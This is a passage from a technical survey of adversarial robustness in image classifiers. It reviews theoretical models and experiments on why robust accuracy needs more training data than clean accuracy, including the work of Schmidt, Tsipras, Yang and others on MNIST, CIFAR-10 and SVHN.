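$$y\,(w\cdot x) = \|\theta\|_2^2 + \sigma\,\theta\cdot(g + g') + \sigma^2\, g\cdot g'$$

where g′ absorbs the sign y, which does not alter its distribution. The first term is the signal and equals d. The middle term is random with a typical size of about σ√d, and the last has a typical size of σ²√d. Two random vectors in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the noise terms grow only with √d. The signal outweighs them if σ is well below d^(1/4). Schmidt and colleagues prove that if σ is at most a certain constant times d^(1/4), one example gives a clean error of at most 1% with high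 probability.

An attacker can make the noise in w add up instead of cancelling. As calculated in the previous section, the attacker lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, and noise increases ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights. When noise dominates w, the average absolute weight is about 0.8σ/√n, so the attacker lowers the score by about 0.8εσd/√n. This reduction is smaller than the signal d only if n exceeds about 0.64ε²σ². If σ² is proportional to √d, the most noise at which learning from one example still works, the required n is proportional to ε²√d.

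The formal theorem gives the same rate. For ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼, a constant times ε²√d examples are enough for a robust error of at most 1%, again with high probability. For smaller ε, one example is enough.

### One example and ten examples

Suppose d = 3,072, as in a CIFAR-10 photograph, and every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1. Let σ = 3.72, which is half of d^(1/4), and let ε = 0.25. This ε is a quarter of the class mean's size in each coordinate, so it isn't comparable with the 8/255 used in image experiments.

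For a fixed w, the score of a new example follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. Writing Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the two accuracies are

$$\text{clean} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\theta}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right), \qquad \text{robust} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\theta - \varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

With one training example, each weight is ±1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 3.72. The noise hardly affects the average score w·θ, which is about 3,072. The length ‖w‖₂ is about √(3,072 × (1 + 3.72²)) = 213.5, so the scores have a standard deviation of 3.72 × 213.5 = 794. The average score is 3.87 standard deviations above zero, which gives a clean accuracy of 99.99%.

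The average absolute weight is 3.07, so ‖w‖₁ is about 9,446 and the attacker can lower the score by a quarter of that, or 2,361. The remaining 711 is only 0.89 standard deviations above zero, so robust accuracy falls to 81%. Averaging ten examples reduces the noise in each weight to 3.72/√10 = 1.18. The table repeats the calculation for ten examples and for a learner that knows θ exactly.

| | One example | Ten examples | θ known |
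|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, w·θ | 3,072 | 3,072 | 3,072 |
| Sum of absolute weights, ‖w‖₁ | 9,446 | 3,867 | 3,072 |
| Reduction by the attacker, ε‖w‖₁ | 2,361 | 967 | 768 |
| Average score under attack | 711 | 2,105 | 2,304 |
| Standard deviation of the score | 794 | 318 | 206 |
| Clean accuracy | 99.99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Robust accuracy | 81% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The last column shows that a robust classifier exists, so the errors in the first column come entirely from the poor estimate of θ. The table uses typical values of w. The robust accuracy after one training example depends on which example is drawn, and ranges from about 74% to 87% within one standard deviation.

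Two examples give a robust accuracy of about 99%, so robust learning needs very few extra examples in this case. The number of extra examples becomes large only when d is large. If d were 10,000 times larger and σ were still half of d^(1/4), one example would again give nearly perfect clean accuracy, but the averaging classifier would need more than 50 examples to reach even 50% robust accuracy.

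### Why no algorithm can do with many fewer

To rule out the possibility that averaging simply uses examples inefficiently, Schmidt and colleagues worked out everything that n examples can reveal about θ and showed that an attacker can cancel it.

The proof draws each coordinate of θ independently from a standard normal distribution, so the learner starts with no idea of its direction. Let z̄ be the average of the products yᵢxᵢ. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior distribution of θ, meaning what a perfect reasoner would believe about θ after seeing the examples:

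$$\theta \mid \text{data} \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\!\left(\mu,\; \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+n}\,I\right), \qquad \mu = \frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}\,\bar z$$

Given the data, a new positive example follows a normal distribution centred on μ, and a new negative example follows one with the same spread centred on −μ.

Now suppose that no coordinate of μ is larger than ε in absolute value. The attacker can then subtract μ from every positive example and add μ to every negative one, so that both classes follow the same distribution, centred on zero. If a classifier answers "negative" on a share p of that distribution, it is wrong on a share p of the positive examples and 1 − p of the negative ones. Any classifier therefore has an average error of ½, however much computation went into finding it.

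What remains is to find how often μ is small enough. Averaged over θ and the training data, each coordinate of μ is normal with variance n/(σ² + n). Therefore

$$\text{expected robust error} \;\ge\; \frac12\,\Pr\!\left[\sqrt{\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}}\;\max_i |v_i| \le \varepsilon\right], \qquad v \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The largest of d standard normal values is below √(8 log d) with a probability of at least 1 − 1/d. It follows that the robust error is at least ½(1 − 1/d) whenever

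$$n \le \frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma^2}{8\log d}$$

When σ² is proportional to √d, this limit is proportional to ε²√d/log d. It matches the number of examples that averaging needs, apart from constants and the log d factor.

The attacker in this proof removes only the part of the difference between the classes that the training data have revealed. It cannot remove the real difference, because the coordinates of θ have a typical size of 1 and a small ε cannot cancel them. More examples bring μ closer to θ, until the attacker can no longer cancel μ either. In the Gaussian model, then, the classifier is vulnerable because it has too little training data.

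The shift depends on the training data, not the classifier, so it works against every classifier trained on the same examples. This is another way to explain why different networks make the same mistakes. However, the proof covers only classifiers that share a training set, and real attacks also transfer between networks trained on different images.

The bound on error cannot exceed 50%, because a classifier that always gives the same answer is right about one of the two classes under any attack. However, attacks on ordinarily trained image classifiers often succeed on nearly every image. Schmidt and colleagues leave open whether a classifier with high clean accuracy must be that vulnerable when data are scarce.

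For the example with 3,072 inputs, the formula gives 0.0625 × 13.84 / (8 × 8.03), or about 0.013 examples, so the bound doesn't rule out robust learning from a single example. After one example, the largest coordinate of μ is typically close to 1, about four times what the attacker can cancel. With σ still at half of d^(1/4), the sharper inequality with the maximum would need about three million inputs to guarantee a robust error of at least 25% from one example. The theorem proves how the number of examples required grows with dimension, but it doesn't give a usable count for data the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph.

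### Extra examples without labels

One example is an unrealistically small amount of data for clean accuracy. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon and colleagues, who include Schmidt, rescaled the Gaussian model so that n₀ labelled examples give a clean error of at most one third. They did this by setting σ² to √(n₀d). The number needed for robust accuracy is then roughly

$$n_{\text{robust}} \approx n_0\cdot\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

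They also proved that the additional examples need no labels. The learner trains a classifier on the n₀ labelled examples, uses it to guess labels for the unlabelled ones, and then averages the unlabelled examples, each multiplied by its guessed label. A wrong guess subtracts θ instead of adding it. If a third of the guesses are wrong, the signal in the average shrinks to a third of its size, but the noise still averages out as the number of examples grows. The final classifier can therefore be much more robust than the one that guessed the labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar theorem, in which the number of unlabelled examples needed is within a constant factor of the number of labelled ones.

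The method still works when some of the unlabelled examples are irrelevant, but it needs more of them. If only a fraction α of the examples contain any signal, the total number required grows by a factor of 1/α². When half are irrelevant, the learner needs four times as many examples in total and twice as many relevant ones. These theorems mean that if the gap comes from too little data, the shortage may be of images rather than labels, and images are much cheaper to collect.

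### The Bernoulli model

Schmidt and colleagues also had to account for the success of adversarial training on MNIST. To imitate its nearly black-and-white pixels, they built a second model in which every input is +1 or −1. The class pattern θ is an unknown list of +1s and −1s, and each input is correct with a probability slightly above one half:

$$x_i = \begin{cases} y\,\theta_i & \text{with probability } \tfrac12+\tau\\ -y\,\theta_i & \text{with probability } \tfrac12-\tau\end{cases}$$

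Nakkiran's task with many weak clues has the same form, except that here the learner has to discover which value each input tends to take. One example is again enough for a clean error of at most 1% if τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4).

Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. For τ proportional to d^(−1/4) and ε below 3τ, no method of learning a linear classifier can bring the expected robust error below ½ − γ unless n exceeds a constant times

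$$\frac{\varepsilon^2\gamma^2 d}{\log(d/\gamma)}$$

With few examples, the learner has little information about each coordinate of θ, so the average score of any linear classifier is small compared with ‖w‖₁, which determines how far the attacker can lower that score. The formula contains d instead of the Gaussian model's √d, but ε is limited to about d^(−1/4), so at that limit the number of examples required also grows with √d.

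If the perturbation size ε is above 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, however much data it is trained on. The one that uses the true pattern θ is almost always wrong under attack.

A slightly nonlinear classifier avoids both limits. It thresholds each input at zero, the rounding step from Nakkiran's task, and then applies the linear classifier learned from one example. Thresholding undoes any attack with ε below 1, so robust accuracy equals clean accuracy, and one example is enough for a robust error of at most 1%.

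For example, if each of 3,072 inputs matches the class pattern two thirds of the time, τ is one sixth. A linear classifier trained on one example then has an average score of 3,072/9 = 341 with a standard deviation of about 55, so its clean accuracy is nearly 100%. All its weights are +1 or −1, so an attacker with an ε of 0.15 lowers the score by 461, and robust accuracy falls to between 1% and 2%. Averaging three examples raises robust accuracy to about 99%.

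At an ε of 0.6, even a linear classifier that knows θ fails, because the attacker can lower its average score of 1,024 by 1,843. The thresholded classifier trained on one example stays nearly 100% accurate at both limits.

In this model, at an ε of 0.15, more data sharply raises the robust accuracy of linear classifiers, but a different kind of classifier solves the problem without any extra data. An experimenter who trained only linear classifiers might conclude that a shortage of examples had caused the problem. Gains from more data therefore show that data were limiting for the classifiers in the experiment, but do not refute the linearity explanation.

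In the Gaussian model, by contrast, nonlinearity gains nothing because, as Schmidt and colleagues point out, an ordinary linear classifier achieves the best possible robustness. Thresholding does not help because inputs with normal noise take a continuous range of values. Many lie close to any threshold, and an attacker can push them across it.

### Thresholding on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The Bernoulli model predicts that thresholding will reduce the amount of data robust learning needs on MNIST but will help little on photographs, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

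Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of a small convolutional network with a fixed layer that produces two versions of each pixel x, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\varepsilon_{\text{filter}}) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x-\varepsilon_{\text{filter}})$$

The first version is zero for every pixel darker than ε_filter, so it removes small changes to black pixels. The second is zero for every pixel lighter than 1 − ε_filter, so it removes small changes to white pixels. This is less severe than the threshold in the theorem, because a change that one version removes still appears in the other. For adversarially trained networks, ε_filter equaled the perturbation limit used in training.

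They trained networks with and without this layer on MNIST subsets of different sizes and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at limits up to 0.3. Networks with the layer needed significantly fewer training images to reach good robust accuracy. At a limit of 0.1, adding the layer gave nearly the best robustness known at the time, with no other change to the architecture or the training algorithm.

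The original network could already represent these filters, and Mądry and colleagues had found that adversarially trained MNIST networks learn similar ones. Fixing the layer therefore reduced the network's capacity. It helped because the network no longer had to learn the filters from data, so in this case the right nonlinearity replaced training examples.

Thresholding filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. This result fits the theory and counts against the idea that any added nonlinearity will reduce the need for data. But it is weak evidence against the linearity explanation as a whole, because the filters threshold raw pixel values, and there is little reason to do that with photographs. In Allen-Zhu and Li's analysis, the useful threshold acts on features the network has learned, which the CIFAR-10 test did not threshold.

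### From the models to photographs

Schmidt and colleagues proposed that the small size of CIFAR-10 may at least partly explain why a standard convolutional network does not become more robust. The theorem alone cannot establish this explanation, and they name two ways real images may be easier than the Gaussian model. In companion experiments, they varied the number of training images.

The noise in photographs may be smaller than in the calculation with 3,072 inputs. The lower bound on the number of examples is proportional to σ², and nobody has measured σ for photographs. In that calculation, halving σ to 1.86 would raise robust accuracy after training on one example from 81% to nearly 100%.

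A learner may also know something about the class means in advance. The lower bound averages over every possible direction of θ, so it applies to algorithms that must work for nearly all of them. An algorithm could do better on the few directions that occur in real images and worse on the rest. Suppose the learner knows that θ is constant within each block of 2 × 2 pixels. Each example then gives four noisy measurements of the same unknown number, so it provides as much information about θ as four examples would without that knowledge. In the same calculation, that would be enough for nearly 100% robust accuracy.

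Convolutional and pooling layers already build some knowledge of this kind into a network, and Schmidt and colleagues suggest that adding more could help. If so, a different architecture could reduce the amount of data needed, even if too little data causes the gap.

In the rescaled version from Carmon and colleagues, the proof of a gap requires √(d/n₀) to be much larger than 1/ε². For 3,072 inputs and an ε of 0.25, n₀ would have to be far below 12. Even for the largest ε that the model allows, just under 0.5, it would have to be far below 192. Researchers train CIFAR-10 classifiers on 50,000 images, and the theorem does not cover a task that needs thousands of examples for clean accuracy at this dimension. The Gaussian model therefore cannot literally fit CIFAR-10 and can only suggest a mechanism.

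Later theorems extended the result to other data. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) proves both the one-example result and a lower bound for robust learning in a more general class of Gaussian models. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, found the best achievable rate for mixtures of two Gaussians under many kinds of perturbation limit. The excess robust error, meaning the amount by which a learned classifier's robust error exceeds the lowest possible one, is of order

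$$e^{-\left(\frac18+o(1)\right)r^2}\,\frac{d}{n}$$

Here r is an adversarial signal-to-noise ratio. It measures how far apart the classes are, relative to the noise, after the attacker has moved them closer together. The o(1) term goes to zero in the limit.

Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, point out that the gap in these models depends on overlapping classes. Clean and robust excess error both fall in proportion to d/n. The two errors differ because an attack raises the lowest possible error, even for a learner that knows θ. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead studied classes that some linear classifier can separate perfectly under attack, and found that the result depends on how much room the attack leaves between the classes.

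A large gap between clean and robust error remains when the classes are only just far enough apart for a perfectly robust boundary to exist. For any learning algorithm, there is such a dataset on which its expected robust error is at least of order d/n, while a standard method that maximizes the distance between the boundary and the examples has a clean error of order 1/n. Only one boundary is perfectly robust in this case. To find it, the learner has to see examples at the very edges of the classes, and the number it needs grows with d. Clean accuracy is easier to achieve because any boundary that separates the classes is enough.

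The dependence on dimension can disappear when the classes stay well separated under attack. Bhattacharjee and colleagues combined adversarial training with the perceptron, an algorithm that corrects a linear classifier each time it makes a mistake. Their version attacks each training example and updates the weights if the classifier gets the attacked version wrong. Its expected robust error is at most of order ρ²/n, where ρ is the diameter of the data, including every permitted perturbation, divided by the margin that remains under attack. If ρ stays fixed as d grows, robust learning needs only a constant factor more examples than clean learning.

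They argue that many real tasks have well-separated classes, which would make the pessimistic bounds a poor guide to photographs. But their optimistic bound requires that a linear classifier can separate the classes, either on the raw inputs or after a fixed transformation. Raw photographs do not meet this condition. The linear classifier that Fawzi and colleagues trained on aeroplanes and cars mislabelled 14.5% of its training images before any attack. A fixed transformation might separate the categories, but the bound would then depend on the margin between the transformed classes, and perturbations nearly as large as that margin would leave almost none of it.

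## Proofs that more examples may not close the gap

In most of the tasks in the previous section, a robust classifier exists and a learner with enough examples will find it. Other theorists have built tasks in which even unlimited data cannot make a classifier both highly accurate and robust, or in which the accuracy lost to adversarial training grows with the training set. The tasks are artificial, and many of the proofs cover only linear models. The main response to these proofs uses measured distances between real images.

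### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe a task with a label y of +1 or −1 and d + 1 inputs. The first input is moderately reliable, and each of the others is only a faint clue:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

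Suppose p is 0.95 and there are 3,072 weak inputs with η = 3/√d, or 0.054. The sign of a single weak input matches the label 52% of the time. But the average of all of them has a standard deviation of 0.018, so it typically lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses this average has a clean accuracy of 99.87%, compared with 95% for one that uses only the reliable input.

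An attacker with ε = 2η, or 0.108, can move the mean of every weak input from ηy to −ηy. The weak inputs then follow exactly the distribution of the opposite class, and the averaging classifier is right only 0.13% of the time. The reliable input is safe, because a change of 0.108 cannot turn +1 into −1. Tsipras and colleagues prove that for any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ,

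$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

On clean data, the reliable input contradicts the weak inputs in 5% of examples, and the weak inputs are right each time. A very accurate classifier therefore has to follow the weak inputs when the two conflict. Under attack, the weak inputs always indicate the wrong label, so they conflict with the reliable input in the 95% of examples where it is right. The classifier cannot distinguish these conflicts from the clean ones because the inputs look the same.

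A classifier with 99% clean accuracy gets at most a fifth of the clean conflicts wrong, so it gets at most a fifth of the attacked conflicts right. This limits its robust accuracy to 19%. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. A classifier that uses only the reliable input reaches 95% on both measures.

The proof covers every classifier and assumes full knowledge of the distribution, so neither more examples nor a more nonlinear network would help. Rounding defeated the attack in Nakkiran's task but fails here because the clues vary continuously.

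For an adversarially trained classifier, the result concerns the accuracy cost. Tsipras and colleagues show that adversarial training of a linear classifier on this task gives the weak inputs zero weight, so clean and robust accuracy are both 95%. The accuracy cost is nearly five points, but the clean-robust gap is zero, and with unlimited data there is no robust generalization gap either. Their own CIFAR-10 networks, a standard ResNet trained at several perturbation limits, look different (all figures in percentages or percentage points):

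| Perturbation limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy cost | Clean-robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64 | 69.92 | 2.56 | 19.72 |
| 4/255 | 86.54 | 57.79 | 5.66 | 28.75 |
| 8/255 | 79.57 | 41.93 | 12.63 | 37.64 |

The loss in accuracy rises with the limit, as expected if a stronger attacker makes more features unusable. But the clean-robust gap is about three to eight times as large as that loss, and the theorem does not explain it. Training on an even mix of clean and attacked images at 8/255 raised clean accuracy by 5.15 points and lowered robust accuracy by 4.37. This is the expected kind of trade-off, but it is far too small to account for a gap of 38 points.

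### Non-robust features in photographs

Tsipras and colleagues call the weak inputs non-robust features, patterns that predict the label but that an attacker can reverse within the perturbation limit. In 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested whether photographs contain such features. They perturbed training images until a network assigned each one a chosen wrong class, relabelled the images with those classes and trained a new network on them. Every label looked wrong to a person, yet the new network classified unmodified test images better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the class in real photographs.

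Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced this result but found that it covers only some adversarial examples. They compared each attacked network with four others that differed only in their random starting weights. If a perturbation manipulates a real feature of the data, it should change the other networks' outputs too. They also built adversarial examples designed not to transfer to the other networks. About 86% of these went back to their original label after random crops, rotations and colour changes, compared with 4.5% of ordinary PGD examples. They call such examples bugs of one particular network.

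Attacks on adversarially trained networks relied mainly on non-robust features only at much larger perturbations, around 32/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on SVHN, so many of the errors that remain at 8/255 may have another cause. The theorem's crucial assumption is that the robust features in photographs are too unreliable to replace the non-robust ones, and the existence of non-robust features does not establish this. Tsipras and colleagues concede that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier may exist for a given benchmark, and that networks might use non-robust features anyway.

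### When more data widens the accuracy cost

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, but ordinary training overtook it as the training set grew. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) tried to explain the widening gap between the two methods, which they measured as a difference in clean test loss.

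Their main task is a version of the Gaussian model in which an input has signal μ and noise σ. The classifier is linear, with every weight between −W and W, and the loss is simply −y(w·x), the negative of the score. Training then comes down to one decision per input. Let z̄ⱼ be the average of yxⱼ over the n training examples, an estimate of the signal in input j. Ordinary training gives that input a weight of W or −W, depending on the sign of z̄ⱼ. Under attack, using the input costs an extra ε|wⱼ|, so the best choice is

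$$w_j = \begin{cases} W\,\mathrm{sgn}(\bar z_j) & \text{if } |\bar z_j| > \varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{if } |\bar z_j| < \varepsilon\end{cases}$$

The robust classifier ignores any input whose estimated signal is below the perturbation limit. The table gives the average clean score per input for μ = 1, σ = 2 and W = 1, the values Chen and colleagues used in their illustration. A higher score means a lower loss.

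| Training examples | Ordinary training | Adversarial, ε = 0.9 | Adversarial, ε = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1,600 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

When ε is below the signal, the accuracy cost first grows and then shrinks to zero. Ordinary training needs only the sign of the signal, which a few examples reveal, while adversarial training has to establish that the signal exceeds ε. Chen and colleagues prove that the cost keeps growing at least until n reaches

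$$\max\Big\{\tfrac32,\; 2\log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon/\mu}\Big\}\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\Big)^2$$

This is about 18 examples for ε = 0.9 and 37 for ε = 0.99. When ε is above the signal, the gap grows with every additional example, because more data makes the robust classifier more likely to ignore the input. The ratio of ε to μ therefore determines the regime, and the noise affects how long the growth lasts. Chen and colleagues find the same two regimes in the Bernoulli model, apart from small oscillations.

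Min, Chen and Karbasi (2021), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, studied the robust classifier's clean loss itself rather than its difference from the ordinary classifier's. They report that more data always lowers this loss under a weak attack and eventually raises it under an attack at least as strong as the signal. When the attack is slightly weaker than the signal (ε slightly below μ), they report "double descent", in which the loss falls, rises for a while and then falls again.

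The double descent does not follow from the training problem as they define it. When ε is below μ, more examples make z̄ⱼ more likely to exceed ε and less likely to fall below −ε, so the average clean score can only rise, as it does in the column for 0.9. The published results seem to give ignored inputs a weight of the wrong sign instead of zero. Chen and colleagues state that the difference in loss tends to 2μW per input when ε exceeds μ. That would require a weight of −W, although zero has a lower worst-case loss. Using zero halves the limit, but both of their regimes remain. More data can also still help at first and then hurt, but only when ε exceeds μ, as in the column for 1.1.

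The linear loss is a larger obstacle to applying these theorems to networks, because it can change greatly while accuracy stays the same. With 3,072 such inputs, 100 examples and ε = 1.1, the robust classifier keeps about 950 inputs, and its average score is 31% of the ordinary classifier's. That score is still 15 standard deviations above zero, so the robust classifier's clean accuracy is nearly 100%, practically the same as the ordinary classifier's. Min and colleagues partly address this with a second, two-dimensional task in which they count errors directly. They prove that more data always lowers clean accuracy on this task if the perturbations are large enough.

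They also note that perturbations in practice usually do not exceed the signal. But in a deep network, some learned features may be strong and others weak. The weak inputs in Tsipras and colleagues' example have a signal of only ε/2, so adversarial training on more data would discard them more reliably. If photographs contain many features like these, more images could increase the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training while still improving robust accuracy. The theorems do not predict that the clean-robust gap or the robust generalization gap will widen.

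### Attack strength as a threshold

In *Phase Transition from Clean Training to Adversarial Training*, Xing, Song and Cheng (2022) asked how strong an attack must be before adversarial training stops behaving like ordinary training. For linear regression with d inputs, n examples and an ℓ2 limit on the attack, they found a threshold of order √(d/n). Ordinary estimates of the coefficients have errors of the same order, so an attack well below the threshold changes the solution by less than the sampling noise does.

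Well above the threshold, the two solutions differ clearly. If the number of inputs also grows in proportion to the number of examples, the adversarially trained coefficients shrink to zero, so the model always predicts zero. The "phase transition" describes orders of magnitude as n grows, so it does not imply a sudden jump at one exact value of ε.

More data lowers the threshold, so adversarial training starts to differ from ordinary training at smaller perturbations. Xing and colleagues warn against concluding that more data is harmful, because a larger sample also brings adversarial training closer to its own correct solution. Their theorem compares the two training processes and is only indirectly relevant to the loss of accuracy.

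The proof extends to very wide two-layer networks under special starting conditions, but not to the networks that researchers use on CIFAR-10. For those, Xing and colleagues instead measured a threshold, the largest ε at which the adversarial training loss stays below the clean test loss of an ordinarily trained network. For an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the clean test loss was 0.184. The adversarial training loss was 0.180 at ε = 0.5/255 and 0.215 at 1/255, so the threshold is near 0.5/255, a sixteenth of the usual limit.

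Between no attack and an attack of 2/255, accuracy fell from 94.05% to 81.01% on test images and from 97.43% to 87.22% on training images. Most of the drop also appeared on the training images, where a shortage of examples is not the obvious cause. But Xing and colleagues kept each network from the point in training where its adversarial test loss was lowest, and further training might have fitted the training images better. The threshold places 8/255 far inside the difficult range but does not explain why that range is difficult.

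### Attacks aimed at the signal

Adversarial training can also lower robust accuracy itself. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) proves this for a linear classification task with fewer examples than features. One feature is +r/2 or −r/2 depending on the label, and the rest are noise. The attacker can change only the informative feature, by less than r/2, so a perfectly robust classifier exists.

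With few examples, the noise inputs happen to separate the training set as well. Adversarial training moves the informative values of the two classes closer together, so a method that maximizes the margin gives relatively more weight to the noise inputs. With r = 12, 1,000 inputs, 50 examples, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an attack of size 4, ordinary training gives about 99.6% robust accuracy and adversarial training about 81% in the middle of the range that the theorem allows. With more data, the noise inputs no longer separate the classes by accident, so in this case a shortage of examples does cause the failure.

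The paper includes a similar result for real images. When the attacker could black out a 2 × 2 patch, adversarial training on small subsets of CIFAR-10 produced a higher robust error than ordinary training, though it helped on larger subsets. The harmful effect also occurred with motion blur and changed lighting on photographs of birds.

These attacks concentrate on the object that the classifier must recognize. An ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 spreads small changes over the whole image, and adversarial training on the full CIFAR-10 dataset greatly improves robust accuracy against it. The theorem therefore describes a different failure from the one that causes the clean-robust gap.

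### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that photographs do not have the overlapping classes that the trade-off theorem requires. For each image, they searched the training set for the nearest image with a different label, taking the largest change in any colour value as the distance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest distances were:

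| Dataset | Twice ε | Between training images | From a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |

Two images more than 2ε apart cannot become identical even if an attacker moves each by ε. The smallest distance is 3.4 times 2ε on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 times 2ε on SVHN. The SVHN figure leaves out three training images, including a duplicate with two different labels.

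Yang and colleagues then prove that separated classes allow a perfect classifier. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. An attacker who moves an image by less than r leaves it closer to its own class than to any other. If the measured distances held for all possible images, this classifier would make no errors on perturbations of up to about 27/255 on CIFAR-10 and 12/255 on SVHN, so the accuracy cost and the clean-robust gap would both be zero. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

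The measurements are weaker evidence for this than they look. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem concerns every image the distribution could produce, but they measured only samples. Samples from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though no classifier for that task can be both highly accurate and robust. In the version with 3,072 weak inputs, random noise makes two examples nearly always differ widely in at least one input. Among 50,000 examples, the closest pair with different labels would be about 3.8 apart, roughly 18 times 2ε, so by this measure the task looks much better separated than CIFAR-10.

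Yang and colleagues also trained wide ResNets with access to the test images. Accuracy on attacked test images reached 99.99% on CIFAR-10 and 99.90% on SVHN. This is good evidence against the strongest form of the linearity explanation, in which networks built from ReLUs cannot represent a robust classifier for these images. It is little evidence about performance on new images, since a network can memorize the images and labels it trained on.

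### Existence and learnability

The perfect classifier uses the distance from an image to every possible member of each class, but a learner has only the training images. A new photograph of a cat may be 0.22 from the nearest training image of a dog and farther than that from every training image of a cat. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that robust learning can require a number of examples proportional to the number of input dimensions, even when a linear boundary separates the classes perfectly under attack.

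Robust generalization may also require an impractically large network. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that a ReLU network of reasonable size can classify separated training data perfectly under attack. However, low robust error on test data can require a network whose size grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, even if a linear boundary separates the classes. The theorem thus explains the robust generalization gap by network size instead of the number of examples. This is a worst-case result, and if images lie on a surface with only k dimensions, a network size exponential in k is enough.

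Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 without the test images. It classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly, but only 43.5% of attacked test images. On SVHN, the figures were about 80% and 54.2%.

They then added dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to limit overfitting. For one TRADES network on CIFAR-10, the robust generalization gap fell from 42.7 to 26.5 points, but robust test accuracy rose by only 3.7 points. The rest of the reduction came from lower accuracy on the attacked training images. On SVHN, dropout raised another TRADES network's robust test accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4% and its clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%, with no additional images. So at least on SVHN, part of the shortfall came from how the network used its data.

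## Experiments that change the amount of training data

Dropout raised one network's robust accuracy on SVHN by eight points without additional images, so low robust accuracy alone does not show that a dataset is too small. Researchers can test the data explanation more directly by changing the number of training images and measuring the effect on clean and robust accuracy. They have done this by training on subsets of the standard datasets and by adding real photographs or computer-generated images.

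### Training on subsets

Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Each subset had balanced classes and included every image from the next smaller subset. They trained with PGD at several perturbation limits, and without any attack, then tested each network against 20 steps of PGD. For each subset size and test limit, they kept the best accuracy achieved with any training limit or network size, so that the curves would describe the dataset rather than one network.

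On all three datasets, reaching a given level of robust accuracy required many more images than reaching the same level of clean accuracy. SVHN is the most informative case because it has more than 600,000 training images, including the extra set, which is enough for the accuracy curves to flatten. Clean accuracy reached its maximum with far fewer images than robust accuracy did, and between those two points additional images improved only robust accuracy, as the data explanation predicts.

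However, the two curves mostly come from different networks. Ordinary training usually gave the best clean accuracy, while adversarial training with the largest perturbation limit gave the best robust accuracy under almost every attack. The distance between the curves therefore includes both the gap between a single network's clean and robust accuracy and the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. The curves also don't show how high robust accuracy would climb with more data. If it levels off well below clean accuracy, the rest of the gap must have a cause other than too little data.

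CIFAR-10 is too small for this kind of flattening to appear. The main evidence on CIFAR-10 is the wide ResNet described earlier, which fully fitted its attacked training images but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly.

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, repeated the experiment with 1,000, 3,000, 9,000 and 27,000 images and with the full training sets. On MNIST, robust test accuracy stopped improving at 27,000 images. On CIFAR-10, it was still rising at the full 50,000, while robust accuracy on the training images fell. Both changes narrowed the robust generalization gap. The fall in training accuracy suggests that a network of fixed size would fit a much larger dataset poorly.

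A subset experiment can mislead if every network makes the same number of passes through its data, because a network with fewer images then also gets fewer updates. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, avoided this by doubling the number of passes whenever they halved the dataset. They did not use adversarial training. Most of their robust networks were 1-Lipschitz, meaning that moving the input by some Euclidean distance moves the output by at most that distance. This property makes it possible to compute certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound.

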